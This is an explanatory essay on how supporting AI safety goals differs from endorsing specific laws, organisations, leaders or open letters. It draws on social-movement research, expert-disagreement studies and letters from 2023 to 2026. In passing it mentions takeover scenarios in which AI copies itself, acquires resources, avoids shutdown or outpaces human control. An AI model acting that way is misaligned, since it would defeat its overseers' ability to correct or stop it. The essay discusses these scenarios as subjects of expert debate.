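# Supporting AI safety goals without endorsing a particular law, organisation or leader

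## The risk, the goal, the remedy and the people who speak for them

The goal of AI safety is to prevent severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence, including humans losing control of it. The worst such harm would be existential, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Many people who share this goal disagree about whether governments should ban the most powerful systems, regulate them or leave safety to the companies. They also disagree about which campaign groups deserve money and whether to trust executives who warn of catastrophe while building the technology.

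One example is Boaz Barak, who describes himself as a computer science professor at Harvard and a member of OpenAI's alignment team, which works on getting AI systems to do what people intend. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that could "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". Barak declined to sign it. In a reply to Max Tegmark's post *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* (2025), he called the statement vague and likely to lead to bad laws. He also said that AI needs thoughtful regulation, and encouraged any OpenAI colleague who wanted to sign to do so.

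In July 2026 Barak did sign "Pacing the Frontier", a letter from employees of the leading AI companies. Barak's name is nineteenth on the copy of the list of signatories that the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) posted as *Pacing the Frontier*. The signatories ask the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development in case that becomes necessary, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, but they do not ask anyone to slow down now.

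Barak may have changed his mind in those nine months, but he could also have held the same view throughout, because the two texts ask for different things. Dean Ball, a policy writer who later joined OpenAI, did the same more vocally. He attacked the 2025 statement as counterproductive, as Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) recounts in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, and then signed the 2026 letter. Ball explained that he did not know whether a slowdown would ever be needed, but thought it negligent to have no plan for one.

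Their choices are easier to follow if one keeps five judgements apart:

1. The risk is real: advanced AI could cause a catastrophe.
2. Reducing that risk is a priority, compared with everything else that money, law and attention could go to.
3. A given remedy (a statute, a treaty, a pause in training new models, a company's own policy) would reduce the risk at an acceptable cost.
4. A given organisation deserves support.
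5. A given leader deserves trust.

Even the claim about the risk is several claims. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group with one of the bleakest views in the field, describes experts as split between a 2–20% chance that AI destroys civilisation and a chance above 90% (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*). Researchers also disagree about the mechanism. According to *More Was Possible*, Asterisk's review of MIRI's 2025 book, most researchers who worry about an AI takeover doubt MIRI's picture of a single system that rapidly becomes able to defeat all of humanity.

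The size of the risk doesn't alone determine how much priority it deserves. Nate Kratzer, a data scientist at Meta, signed the 2026 letter and commented that the most likely outcomes of AI are good, but that the chance of catastrophe is still high enough to take seriously. Someone who thinks catastrophe is more likely than Kratzer does could still conclude that nothing can be done about it and work on malaria instead.

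Some people support preparing for a remedy while doubting the remedy itself, so "for" and "against" don't cover every position. Danny Sawyer, a research scientist at Google, thinks that deliberately pacing AI will be extremely difficult and could do more harm than good. Sawyer signed anyway, reasoning that if somebody is going to attempt it, a planned attempt is better than one improvised in a crisis.

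Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters that the company had helped shape the letter's language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A reader who distrusts Altman has a reason to check the wording carefully, but not yet a reason to think it is wrong. Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI called his signature "a bit of a conflicted endorsement" because he firmly opposes regulatory capture (companies bending the rules in their own favour) and is wary of what any government might do with technology this powerful.

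One judgement can still inform another. A person with no time to read a long bill may sensibly ask who wrote it, and an organisation's record is some evidence about its next proposal. But this evidence is weak, and it has no bearing on whether the risk is real.

### Movements and the organisations that claim to serve them

In *Resource Mobilization and Social Movements*, the sociologists McCarthy and Zald (1977) distinguish a social movement from the organisations that pursue its goals. They define a movement as "a set of opinions and beliefs in a population" that represents preferences for changing some part of how society works or who gets what. A social movement organisation is a formal body that identifies its goals with those preferences and tries to carry them out. Their example is the American civil rights movement, which included the large part of the population that wanted justice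 for Black Americans. The NAACP, the Congress of Racial Equality and several other groups each represented and shaped that preference.

Separating a movement from its organisations lets McCarthy and Zald make three points that a looser definition hides. No movement mobilises everyone who agrees with it, several organisations usually speak for the same movement, and those organisations can grow or shrink while the number of people who hold the view stays the same. They cite the campaign for Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people. Older Americans joined groups lobbying for it only after the legislation was before Congress, and a lobbying group created by the AFL-CIO, the trade union federation, did the organising. The amount of campaigning is therefore a poor guide to how many people supported the goal beforehand.

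McCarthy and Zald also assume that an organisation, once it exists, behaves as though its survival came first. They offer this as a modelling assumption, but anyone who accepts even part of it has grounds for judging a group separately from its cause. Later sociologists have not kept the whole theory, though its definitions don't depend on its hypotheses. *Soc 924*, a University of Wisconsin reading list, describes some of the paper's hypotheses as clearly wrong and others as quite useful.

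By these definitions the AI safety movement is everybody who wants severe harm from AI prevented, and a fairly small set of organisations claims to speak for them. *Book Review: If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, introduces MIRI, which Eliezer Yudkowsky founded, as the original one. MIRI's leaders argue that building superintelligence with present methods would probably kill everyone. The Center for AI Safety is a nonprofit best known for a one-sentence open letter, published in May 2023, which ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Skype's co-creator Jaan Tallinn co-founded the Future of Life Institute, according to SiliconANGLE's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio sign statement urging suspension of AGI development* (2025). The institute has been readier to name a remedy, and its March 2023 letter asked for a pause of at least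 six months in training the most powerful models. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, the center's own letter sought consensus about the risk, while the institute's called for a specific policy on a clear timetable.

PauseAI and Stop AI are activist groups that outsiders easily confuse. Both want a moratorium on superintelligence, but PauseAI would let development resume once it is safe, while Stop AI wants it never to resume. Effective altruism is a movement broader than AI, whose followers try to work out where money and effort do the most good. Many settled on AI risk, and the movement's donors paid for much of the early safety research.

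The frontier developers, meaning the companies that train the most capable models, are harder to classify. The main American ones are OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google, whose AI laboratory is Google DeepMind (Gemini), Meta, and Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX. Much of the movement wants to restrain these companies, yet some of them now voice its goals. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the 2026 letter, and in June Axios reported that Anthropic had become the first frontier developer to call for a globally coordinated way to pause. McCarthy and Zald allow for something like this, noting that even the authorities a movement puts pressure on can become its supporters.

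McCarthy and Zald divide supporters into adherents, who believe in a movement's goals, and constituents, who give an organisation resources such as money, labour, facilities or legitimacy. A well-known person who signs an organisation's letter lends it legitimacy, so the signature is a small contribution of resources as well as an expression of belief. In October 2025 Barak wanted AI regulated but gave the institute's campaign nothing, which made him an adherent of the broad goal but not a constituent of the institute.

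Conversely, McCarthy and Zald point out that people who give a movement money, facilities or even labour may have no commitment to its values. Similarly, people can work for a frontier developer while having serious reservations about what it does. Swante Scholz works for Google and signed the 2026 letter with the comment that "my company" may be feeding a race that makes catastrophe more likely.

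Adherents are likely to far outnumber constituents here, for a reason McCarthy and Zald take from the economist Mancur Olson. If a campaign prevents a catastrophe, everyone benefits, including people who did nothing to help, so each person has an incentive to leave the work to others.

### Diagnosis and prescription

People can also agree with one part of a message and reject another. *What strikes the responsive chord* (Ketelaars, 2016) describes three kinds of framing that David Snow and Robert Benford said in 1988 a movement needs to persuade people. Diagnostic framing identifies a problem and who or what is to blame. Prognostic framing proposes what should be done, including the strategy. (In medicine a prognosis is a forecast, so "prescription" is the clearer word.) Motivational framing gives people who already agree a reason to act.

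Members of a movement can agree on the problem but disagree about the remedy without any of them being confused. Opponents of the death penalty in the United States agree that executions are wrong, but some groups go to court to stop individual executions while others work for abolition.

The signatories of the 2026 letter also agree on the risk, but their comments, in akrolsmir's copy, propose different remedies. The letter warns that AI may soon automate AI research, that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to control the results, and that competition stops any company or country from slowing down alone. Francesca Surraco of Anthropic wants binding regulation now. John Schulman, chief scientist of the start-up Thinking Machines, would like the companies to start designing coordination mechanisms voluntarily, before the government gets involved. Dylan Moore of OpenAI wants the United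 States to keep its lead, while Michael Thiessen of Google wants it to work with China. Micah Carroll of OpenAI can imagine needing an indefinite ban.

Soares, who is outside the companies, responded to the letter clause by clause. Soares called the sentence about AI progress accelerating beyond human control "Solid!" but scorned the passage about developing security measures and strengthening oversight, unable to see what either would do against machines that improve themselves. Soares agreed with much of the letter's account of the risk but disagreed almost entirely with its remedy.

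Diagnosis and remedy are not entirely separate, because a diagnosis includes blame, which narrows the options. A person who blames reckless companies is unlikely to want safety left to them, whereas someone who blames competition can think well of every company involved and still want outside oversight. Some disputes over a bill are really about what caused the problem.

### From agreeing to taking part

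In a 1987 study, Klandermans and Oegema used the Dutch peace movement and a mass demonstration in 1983 to examine where people drop out between sharing a movement's aims and acting on them. They found four separate reasons for staying at home, only the first of which involves disagreement. A person may have no sympathy for the movement. A sympathiser may never be targeted for recruitment. Someone who is targeted may not be motivated to go, and someone who is motivated may face a barrier.

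Klandermans and Oegema argue that each step needs its own theory and asks for different work from the organisers. A leaflet about the danger of missiles, for example, won't help a sympathiser who can't get to the march. Gerhards and Rucht, who studied protest campaigns in West Germany, credit Klandermans and Oegema in *Mesomobilization Contexts* with tying specific explanations to each step.

This is one movement in one country. All four grounds also come up with open letters, although fewer supporters probably drop out before signing, since a signature takes a minute and a march takes a day.

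The simplest reason for not signing a statement is disagreement with it, as when Barak read the 2025 statement and disagreed. Recruitment also matters more than it seems to. On the evening the 2026 letter came out, Andrew Trask, whom Mowshowitz quotes, divided the signatures by staff numbers taken from LinkedIn and got 9.8% for Anthropic, 3.3% for OpenAI and 1.9% for Google and DeepMind. Those figures are not a reliable measure of staff opinion, because the letter had only just come out and its organisers seem to have concentrated on senior people, so many of the missing employees had probably never been asked. There is a similar gap between agreeing and signing among the wider public. The Future of Life Institute's own polling put agreement with its 2025 statement at 64%, but the institute later counted almost 65,000 signatures, a tiny fraction of the number of people who would agree if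 the poll is right.

Motivation and barriers are harder for outsiders to tell apart. *Reasons to sign a statement to ban superintelligence* is a set of answers to people who declined to sign a text backing a ban, some of whom had worked on AI safety research and agreed with its content. Fear is a clearer barrier. Tegmark reported that an employee of a top AI company would have signed the 2025 statement if not for the possible effect on their career. Barak replied that nobody at OpenAI would suffer for signing, and that he knew of no one who had felt pushback over an earlier petition supporting a California AI safety bill. Other commenters reasonably answered that nobody could promise the same about future employers. The 2026 letter lowered that barrier by letting people sign without being named in public. Of the 1,134 signatories listed on 28 July, 267 had done so.

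## Does accepting the risk commit a person to a particular policy?

A person who believes that AI could cause a catastrophe needs several more beliefs before they have a reason to support any particular law. Suppose someone argues that because the risk is real, their country should pause the training of more capable models. The argument needs at least six further premises:

1. The catastrophe is likely enough, and close enough, to justify acting now.
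2. A pause would make it less likely.
3. The costs of a pause, such as delayed medicines, lost income and a weaker military position, will stay within some limit.
4. Some agency can find out who is training what, and can stop them.
5. Rivals abroad will not carry on in a way that cancels the benefit.
6. Avoiding the catastrophe is worth those costs, including to the people who bear them.

Whether a pause would work depends partly on enforcement and how rivals behave, though people argue about these separately. The last premise is about values, so evidence about AI can't settle it. Someone who cares mostly about people alive today, some of whom are ill, may object more strongly to delay than someone who also counts the future generations that extinction would prevent.

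Experts seem to agree more about the risk than about how soon to build advanced AI. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe), surveyed 111 experts, mostly academics. About 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But when Field asked how soon people should build AI that is better at scientific research than the best human scientists, answers ranged from "never" to "as fast as possible", with little consensus even among people in the same line of work. Respondents who wanted such AI soon leaned towards agreeing that people can always turn off a misbehaving system (an average of 3.4 on a five-point scale), while those who never wanted it disagreed (1.8).

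Only a tenth of the people Field contacted replied, so the percentages are a rough guide. Being "concerned" is also a low bar. In the same survey, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are generally overstated, so at least about a fifth agreed with both statements.

### A shared 10% and opposite votes

Suppose Ruth and Omar both put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10%, and their parliament is about to vote on a national pause in AI development. Ruth expects the pause to cut the risk to 6%. Omar expects it to raise the risk to 12%, because development would move to less careful developers abroad. If their only aim is to reduce this risk, Ruth should vote for the pause and Omar against it. Both votes are consistent with their shared belief that the risk is 10%.

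They may disagree about very little. Say they both think the risk would be 4% if development really stopped and 14% if it moved abroad. Write *q* for the chance that it moves. The risk with a pause is then

(1 − *q*) × 4% + *q* × 14%, which comes to 4% plus ten percentage points times *q*.

Ruth puts *q* at 20%, which gives a 6% risk under the pause. Omar puts it at 80%, which gives 12%. The break-even point is 60%, where the pause leaves the risk at 10%. If both estimates were on the same side of 60%, Ruth and Omar would vote the same way, even if they still disagreed about the number.

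| Proposal | Chance that development moves (Ruth / Omar) | Risk with the pause (Ruth / Omar) | Votes (Ruth / Omar) |
|---|---|---|---|
| National pause | 20% / 80% | 6% / 12% | For / against |
| Pause that the main rivals also join | 10% / 30% | 5% / 7% | For / for |
| National pause while rivals recruit the idle researchers | 70% / 90% | 11% / 13% | Against / against |
| National pause, with costs that both rate as equal to five points of risk | 20% / 80% | 6% / 12% | Against / against |

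In the last row, Ruth still thinks the pause would work, but a four-point cut is no longer enough to justify it. The second row matters more for politics because it shows that Omar doesn't oppose pauses in general. A campaigner who counts him as an opponent of AI safety after the national vote loses a supporter of the treaty.

People can also disagree about the size of the risk and vote the same way. Someone who puts the risk at 1%, and thinks the pause would cut it to 0.6%, expects a tenth of the benefit Ruth expects. If they think the pause's costs are small enough, they should still vote with her.

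The 10% is a simplification. CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, argues in *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk* that uncertainty about AI comes more from ignorance than from chance. It gives the example of a die with a star on one face that you have seen, and possibly on three others that you haven't. The chance of rolling a star is at least one in six, but it could be as high as four in six. Similarly, Ruth's 10% might be a fairly firm estimate, while Omar's is a guess from somewhere between 1% and 40%. Omar would then have more reason to prefer measures that he can reverse, or that would tell him more about the risk.

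### When only one means will do

A stricter argument is that anyone who really wants an end must accept the means it requires. In the classic version, from 1785, Immanuel Kant argued that a rational person who wills an end also wills the means that are indispensably necessary to it and within their power. Anyone who wants to prevent a loss of control must therefore want developers not to release a system that would escape control, because such a release would defeat the goal. Licensing, liability law, a treaty and technical research are different ways to pursue that goal, and wanting it doesn't commit a person to any particular one of them. It does commit them to wanting enough of these measures to achieve it, which gives some force to the charge that someone who opposes every actual bill does not support the goal.

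The principle also allows a person to give up the end if they find the only available means intolerable. For instance, someone might decide they would rather live with a 1% risk than stop the research.

Yudkowsky and Soares, the leaders of MIRI, hold that an international halt is necessary. They argue that developers train modern AI without choosing or understanding the drives it ends up with, that tests on weaker systems would not show how a superintelligence behaves, and that nobody gets a second try if the first one goes wrong. They add that a halt in one country isn't enough, because any developer anywhere could build a superintelligence. Anyone who accepts all of this and hasn't given up on survival cannot rationally oppose a halt.

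But accepting "all of this" means accepting much more than that the risk is real. Yudkowsky and Soares's description of the danger includes the claim that the other remedies fail, so the policy seems to follow directly from it. Ruth and Omar's 10% doesn't include that claim. The dispute with people who share the worry but reject the halt is therefore mostly about whether the halt is necessary.

For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2023), Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues asked a group of experts who were worried about AI how various events before 2030 would change their forecasts. The median expert put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at about 25%. That fell to 2% if researchers found a solution to alignment that most people who had thought carefully about it expected to work. These experts therefore thought that something other than a halt could help, but they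 gave such a solution only a 5% chance of arriving before 2030. Their pessimism is close to that of Yudkowsky and Soares at MIRI, who think alignment is possible in principle but far out of reach on the present timetable. They argue that a halt would give researchers time to solve it.

Other members of the group saw hope in ordinary policy. One lowered their forecast from 21% to 18% during the project because it now seemed likely that at least the EU and the US would adopt regulation that meaningfully reduces the risk. Another member criticised alignment strategies that rely heavily on constraints and guardrails, and their argument also strengthens the case for a halt. They argued that somebody will eventually build a highly capable system with a dangerous goal, and that a safe system built earlier helps only if it can stop the dangerous one. A system made safe by limiting what it can do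 probably couldn't stop it.

Some opponents rely on Kant's other qualification, that the means must be within one's power. They may grant that a worldwide halt would work but doubt that any government could get one agreed and enforced. Defenders answer that training the largest models takes huge numbers of specialised chips, which few companies can make and which governments could track. This is also a disagreement about the facts, and two people can have it even if they agree on how great the danger is.

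Even someone persuaded by Yudkowsky and Soares is committed only to some form of halt to AI development. Accepting their argument leaves open how much computing power should trigger the halt, who should inspect the data centres and what should end it. That person could reasonably vote against a draft treaty that got these details wrong.

### Where people part ways over the risk

In the 2023 project, Rosenberg and colleagues studied why informed people disagree so much about the danger. They recruited 11 worried experts, through the funder Open Philanthropy and the effective altruism community, and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters, people with an outstanding record at predicting world events. The two groups spent eight weeks reading, forecasting, arguing and looking for questions whose answers, mostly due by 2030, would change their minds. The sceptics worked a median of 80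 hours and the worried group 31.

In a study by Rosenberg and colleagues, people sceptical of AI risk and people worried about it hardly changed their forecasts. The sceptics' median forecast of an existential catastrophe by 2100 went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's from 25% to 20%. Misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well. Different short-term predictions don't explain much of it either. One of the best questions the researchers found was whether evaluators would conclude by 2030 that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown in the real world, and they expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap.

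The groups were much closer about the long run. The sceptics saw a 30% chance, and the worried group a 40% chance, that AI would cause extinction or some other very bad outcome, such as the loss of half the population, within the next thousand years. Both thought it very likely that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. But the median sceptic expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2450, while the median worried expert expected this in 2045. They differed because the sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted long theoretical arguments, whereas the worried experts thought that past rates of change were a poor guide to something so new.

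Several sceptics nevertheless regarded their own low numbers as alarming. One said that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying should get the same policy response as a 25% chance, since both are "too damn high". This is the reverse of Ruth and Omar's case, because here a large disagreement about the risk makes no difference to the policy.

The participants also considered a pause. The worried group's median forecast was 9% if governments enforced an international pause of at least six months by 2030, and 21.75% if they did not. For the sceptics the figures were 0.09% and 0.10%. Rosenberg and colleagues warn against concluding that the worried experts thought a pause would more than halve the risk. Great powers that had agreed to a pause would already be frightened and cooperating, and most participants seem to have taken that into account. Participants also spent only about ten minutes on each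 forecast. When the worried group spent an hour on a question about AI killing people in two separate incidents, their median forecast of catastrophe in that case fell from 37% to 17%.

The project involved 22 people who were chosen because they disagreed, so it can't show how common each view is. Nobody knows which group forecasts better over such long periods, either. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the project, later checked forecasts on 38 short-term questions from an earlier tournament it had run. Superforecasters and subject experts had done about equally well overall, and both had underestimated AI progress.

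In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) tried to map the same disagreement without bringing anyone together. They took nearly 500 episodes, released between 2018 and March 2026, of the Lex Fridman podcast, a long-interview show whose guests include many AI researchers and executives. Language models split what each guest said about AI's risks into conclusions and premises, and sorted the premises into current facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions and value judgements. The models then paired every optimistic argument about existential risk with every pessimistic one from a different speaker. In about 7,500 of the 9,182 pairs, the two arguments contradicted each other. The models searched each of these pairs for root disagreements, which would remain even if the speakers settled everything else.

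On average, 40% of the roots of disagreement were about cause and effect, 26% were forecasts and 11% concerned values. Only 19% concerned current facts, although facts made up 39% of the premises. One pair is Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who considers the catastrophic risks overstated, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks that nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligence. Both treat extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether people could recover from a serious failure.

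Koçak and colleagues note that the 2023 project also traced the disagreement to forecasts and causal beliefs more than to morals. This is somewhat encouraging, because evidence can change a forecast. But the 2023 participants also disagreed about what counts as good evidence, and eight weeks of discussion did little to narrow that disagreement.

The podcast results are also limited because guests on one programme aren't a sample of experts, and the reasons people give in an interview may not be why they hold their beliefs. Speakers left over 40% of their value judgements unstated, so the models had to infer them. Two doctoral students accepted 196 of 200 extracted arguments without reservation, but these came from thirty summaries the students had already worked through with an earlier version of the output.

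A bigger limit for policy questions is that both studies are about disagreement over the *danger*. People who agree about the danger but disagree about a law could easily be divided by values more often than these guests were. Another of Koçak and colleagues' pairs, Sam Altman and the investor Ray Dalio on employment, gives a hint of this. They agree that AI will eliminate jobs, but two of their four root disagreements are about values, including whether a change that is good on average still calls for urgent government action. This is only one pair, and values accounted for just 7% of the root disagreements in the employment debate as a whole.

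### Agreeing on an action without agreeing on the reasons

People who disagree about some of the premises can still act together. The political philosopher John Rawls called it an *overlapping consensus* when people with incompatible religious or moral doctrines support the same principles of justice, each for their own reasons. A Catholic and an atheist can both defend freedom of conscience. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein described a less demanding kind of agreement, the *incompletely theorised agreement*, in which people decide what to do in a particular case without settling the theory behind it. Three judges may agree that a newspaper should win its case without agreeing on what free speech is for.

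In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) apply Sunstein's idea to the split in AI policy between researchers who concentrate on present harms, such as biased algorithms, and those who worry about much more powerful future systems. They recommend this kind of agreement when the underlying dispute looks unlikely to end soon and a shared practical problem is urgent. One of their examples is rules against AI-generated disinformation, which a person can support to protect the next election or because a society that can't tell what is true will handle advanced AI badly. Their historical model is the group of scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missile systems in the 1950s and 1960s. Its members largely agreed on concrete policy goals and, Stix and Maas argue, prepared the way for the 1972 treaty limiting those systems.

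Ruth and Omar could agree to support a law that requires developers to report large training runs and lets the government track advanced chips. Ruth would want it because nobody can enforce a pause without it, and Omar because it would show whether development is moving abroad.

The usual objection is that such agreements break when someone has to settle the details, and Stix and Maas accept much of it. Because the parties never examined their differences, they don't know where the agreement ends, so it can fail suddenly when a new question comes up. Ruth and Omar's agreement would probably fail when parliament asked whether the agency that tracks the chips may also order developers to stop. Stix and Maas add that an early deal can cut short a conversation that would have led both sides to a better policy. They also concede that the approach assumes AI policy is urgent, which some people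 dispute.

They most want to avoid an agreement on words alone. They give "AI developers should ensure responsible AI development" as an example of a principle too broad to guide anyone, and contrast it with a certification scheme that names its safety tests. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, similarly worry that AI safety and AI ethics researchers who share conferences and committees but avoid the hard questions between them appear more united than they are. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh recommend that the two groups work on shared problems without first trying to reconcile their worldviews. Such work is rare so far. Of over 3,500 papers from the two fields, a language model classified 59 as engaging seriously with the other side and building on what the two have in common, though many of the rest had no particular reason to do so.

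Stix and Maas advise tying an agreement to concrete policies from the start. People then argue about the details earlier, when it is easier to do so, but fewer people will join the agreement. For example, if Ruth and Omar's law had included the power to order a halt, Omar would never have supported it.

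## What signing an open letter does and does not endorse

People who agree on an action but not on the reasons for it often sign an open letter together. Four letters about AI risk have drawn the most attention. The Future of Life Institute called for a pause in March 2023, and the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence statement about extinction two months later. The institute published its statement on superintelligence in October 2025, and AI company employees published their letter, "Pacing the Frontier", in July 2026.

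Read literally, a signature endorses only the text, not the group that wrote it, the other signers, or a bill that somebody later drafts in the same spirit. Mowshowitz, who sees large existential risks in building superintelligence, declined to sign the pause letter, signed the extinction statement and the 2025 statement, and endorsed the 2026 letter. He could do so without changing his mind about the danger, because signing each text means accepting something different.

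| Text | What a signer accepts | What the text leaves open | Who signed | Who did not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Developers should stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months | How to measure "more powerful", and what happens after six months | Elon Musk, Steve Wozniak, many AI professors | Mowshowitz; the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind |
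| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority | The size of the risk, its cause and every remedy | Those same three company heads, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio | People who think the risk is negligible |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Nobody should develop superintelligence until two conditions hold | What counts as superintelligence, and who would enforce the ban | Hinton, Bengio, Prince Harry, Steve Bannon | Boaz Barak, Dean Ball, the heads of the US frontier developers |
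| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | The US government should support work on tools for pacing AI development | Whether and when to use the tools, and what they would be | Barak, Ball, Anthropic's chief executive, over 1,100 other AI company employees | Almost everyone at xAI |

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) contains by far the most demands. Its signers call for a public, verifiable pause that covers all the key companies, and for a government moratorium if the companies don't act quickly. They also ask for shared safety protocols with outside auditors, and for seven further measures that range from watermarks on AI output to legal liability for harm. According to Fortune (2023), early signatories included Musk, Apple co-founder Wozniak and Emad Mostaque, who ran Stability AI.

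The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* is a single sentence of 22 words. Its signers accept that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. This claim was modest enough for the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to sign with the climate campaigner Bill McKibben and the congressman Ted Lieu, but someone who thinks the risk is negligible can't honestly sign it. Nobody from Meta, whose chief AI scientist at the time was the sceptic Yann LeCun, is among the leading names on the center's page.

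Signers of the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* call for a ban on building superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and controllably, and until there is "strong public buy-in". The Center for AI Safety described the signatories as the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) names the Duke and Duchess of Sussex alongside Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, uses the statement to sort people into two camps in *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* He invited the chief executive of every American frontier developer to sign, and he reports in the same piece that none did. If he counts xAI as a frontier developer, those who declined include Musk, who had signed the pause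 letter.

*AI company heads should sign the Superintelligence Statement (by their professed values)* argues that these refusals are inconsistent. Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind have said they would slow down if they could, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic has wished for more time. The post finds little difference between such remarks and the statement, but a chief executive who would slow down if everyone else did may still reject a ban that lasts until the public approves. Amodei later signed the 2026 letter, which fits his wish for more time better than signing the call for a ban would have.

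The 2026 signatories want the US government to back international work on "technical and governance tools" that would let the world control the pace of automated AI development. On akrolsmir's copy of the list, 533 of the 1,134 signatories worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google, 62 at Meta and 18 elsewhere. The programmer Simon Willison noted that the total had reached 1,324 by 2 August. xAI was the only company Mowshowitz found conspicuously missing.

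At least six people signed both the 2023 extinction statement and the 2026 letter: Amodei, Anca Dragan, John Schulman, Dawn Song, Ilya Sutskever and Wojciech Zaremba. Some had changed employers in between, including Song and Dragan, who went from being professors at Berkeley to vice-presidents at Meta and Google respectively.

### How to write a letter that more people can sign

Each claim in a letter gives somebody a reason not to sign it. If a letter makes seven claims, 90% of experts accept each one, and rejecting one claim makes an expert no more likely to reject another, then only about 48% of experts (0.9⁷) accept the whole letter, compared with 90% for a letter that makes only one of the claims. The actual loss is smaller because experts who reject one claim often reject others too, as when someone who dislikes one regulation also dislikes another. But a drafter who wants many signatures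 still has good reason to keep the letter short.

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, told the New York Times that the center kept the extinction statement short because a long list of proposed interventions would have diluted the message. On the statement's page, the center also explains that people can find it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that it kept the text succinct to overcome this.

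The center also aimed to create common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge in a group when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. Before May 2023, an AI researcher who worried about extinction might have thought that few colleagues did, and kept quiet to avoid looking foolish. If they all reasoned this way, nobody would speak, however many were worried. A public list of names solves this problem without requiring the signatories to agree on a remedy. The Future of Life Institute gave the same purpose for its 2025 statement, and Schulman gave it as a reason for signing the 2026 letter.

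Jeff Klingner, an engineer at Google, argued in a comment on the 2026 letter that coordinating a slowdown becomes possible once people in the United States, in China and at the various companies can all see that the others want to slow down too. But a list of names only creates common knowledge of agreement with what is in the text, and nothing in the 2026 text calls for a slowdown.

Mowshowitz thinks separating preparation from action was one of the cleverest things about the 2026 letter, because it let people sign even if they doubt that the evidence yet justifies intervening. He also admires the word "pace", which has less history than "pause", "slowdown" or "shutdown". Vie McCoy of OpenAI, who is "not in favor of stopping" and promised to fight any permanent pause, called the letter the first of its kind that seemed meaningfully reasonable.

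The 2026 signatories don't have to agree on how large the risk is either. They accept "a real risk" that AI progress outruns anyone's ability to understand or control the systems, but the letter doesn't put a number on that risk or mention extinction. Michael Tontchev, who works on safety evaluations at Meta, wrote that dealing with a rogue superintelligence would be like playing chess against one: "You will just lose." Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic doesn't think the current pace is dangerous yet. One of them would probably not have signed if the letter had put the risk at 20%.

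A qualification meant to reassure moderates can also put them off. Ball objected to the 2025 statement partly because its ban would last only until scientists agreed that superintelligence was safe. He couldn't see how existing research would continue in practice under an "until proven safe" rule. He told critics that he would have stayed silent if the statement had simply said "we shouldn't do this ever". This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed, because he had assumed that the drafters added the condition to win over people like Ball. Mowshowitz, who reports the exchange, suspects that Ball would have objected to a permanent ban too.

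Drafters can also let signatories explain their own views. The 2025 statement allows each signatory to add an explanation of up to 600 characters, and the 2026 organisers also published comments. This helps the individual more than the letter, because a journalist who reports the number of signatures is unlikely to read the comments.

### What the pause letter's signatories believed

In the spring of 2023, two MIT students studied how closely signatories agree with what they sign. For *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) emailed the first hundred signatories of the pause letter whose addresses were public, along with nearly every early signatory from MIT. They asked for a half-hour interview or, failing that, answers to a questionnaire. They sent 143 emails, received 37 contributions and spoke to 21 people. The questions covered why people had signed, how far they agreed with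 the letter and what worried them about AI.

Almost none of the respondents had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and several thought it was the wrong step. Technology executive Alessandro Perilli doubted that anybody who signed expected one. Computer scientist Ricardo Baeza-Yates thought the letter made the wrong request for the wrong reasons, and another computer scientist, Moshe Vardi, "disagreed with almost every line". One anonymous respondent hadn't read the whole letter. A few did want the pause, including neuroethicist Peter Reiner, who thought it would be wise to give everybody a chance to breathe.

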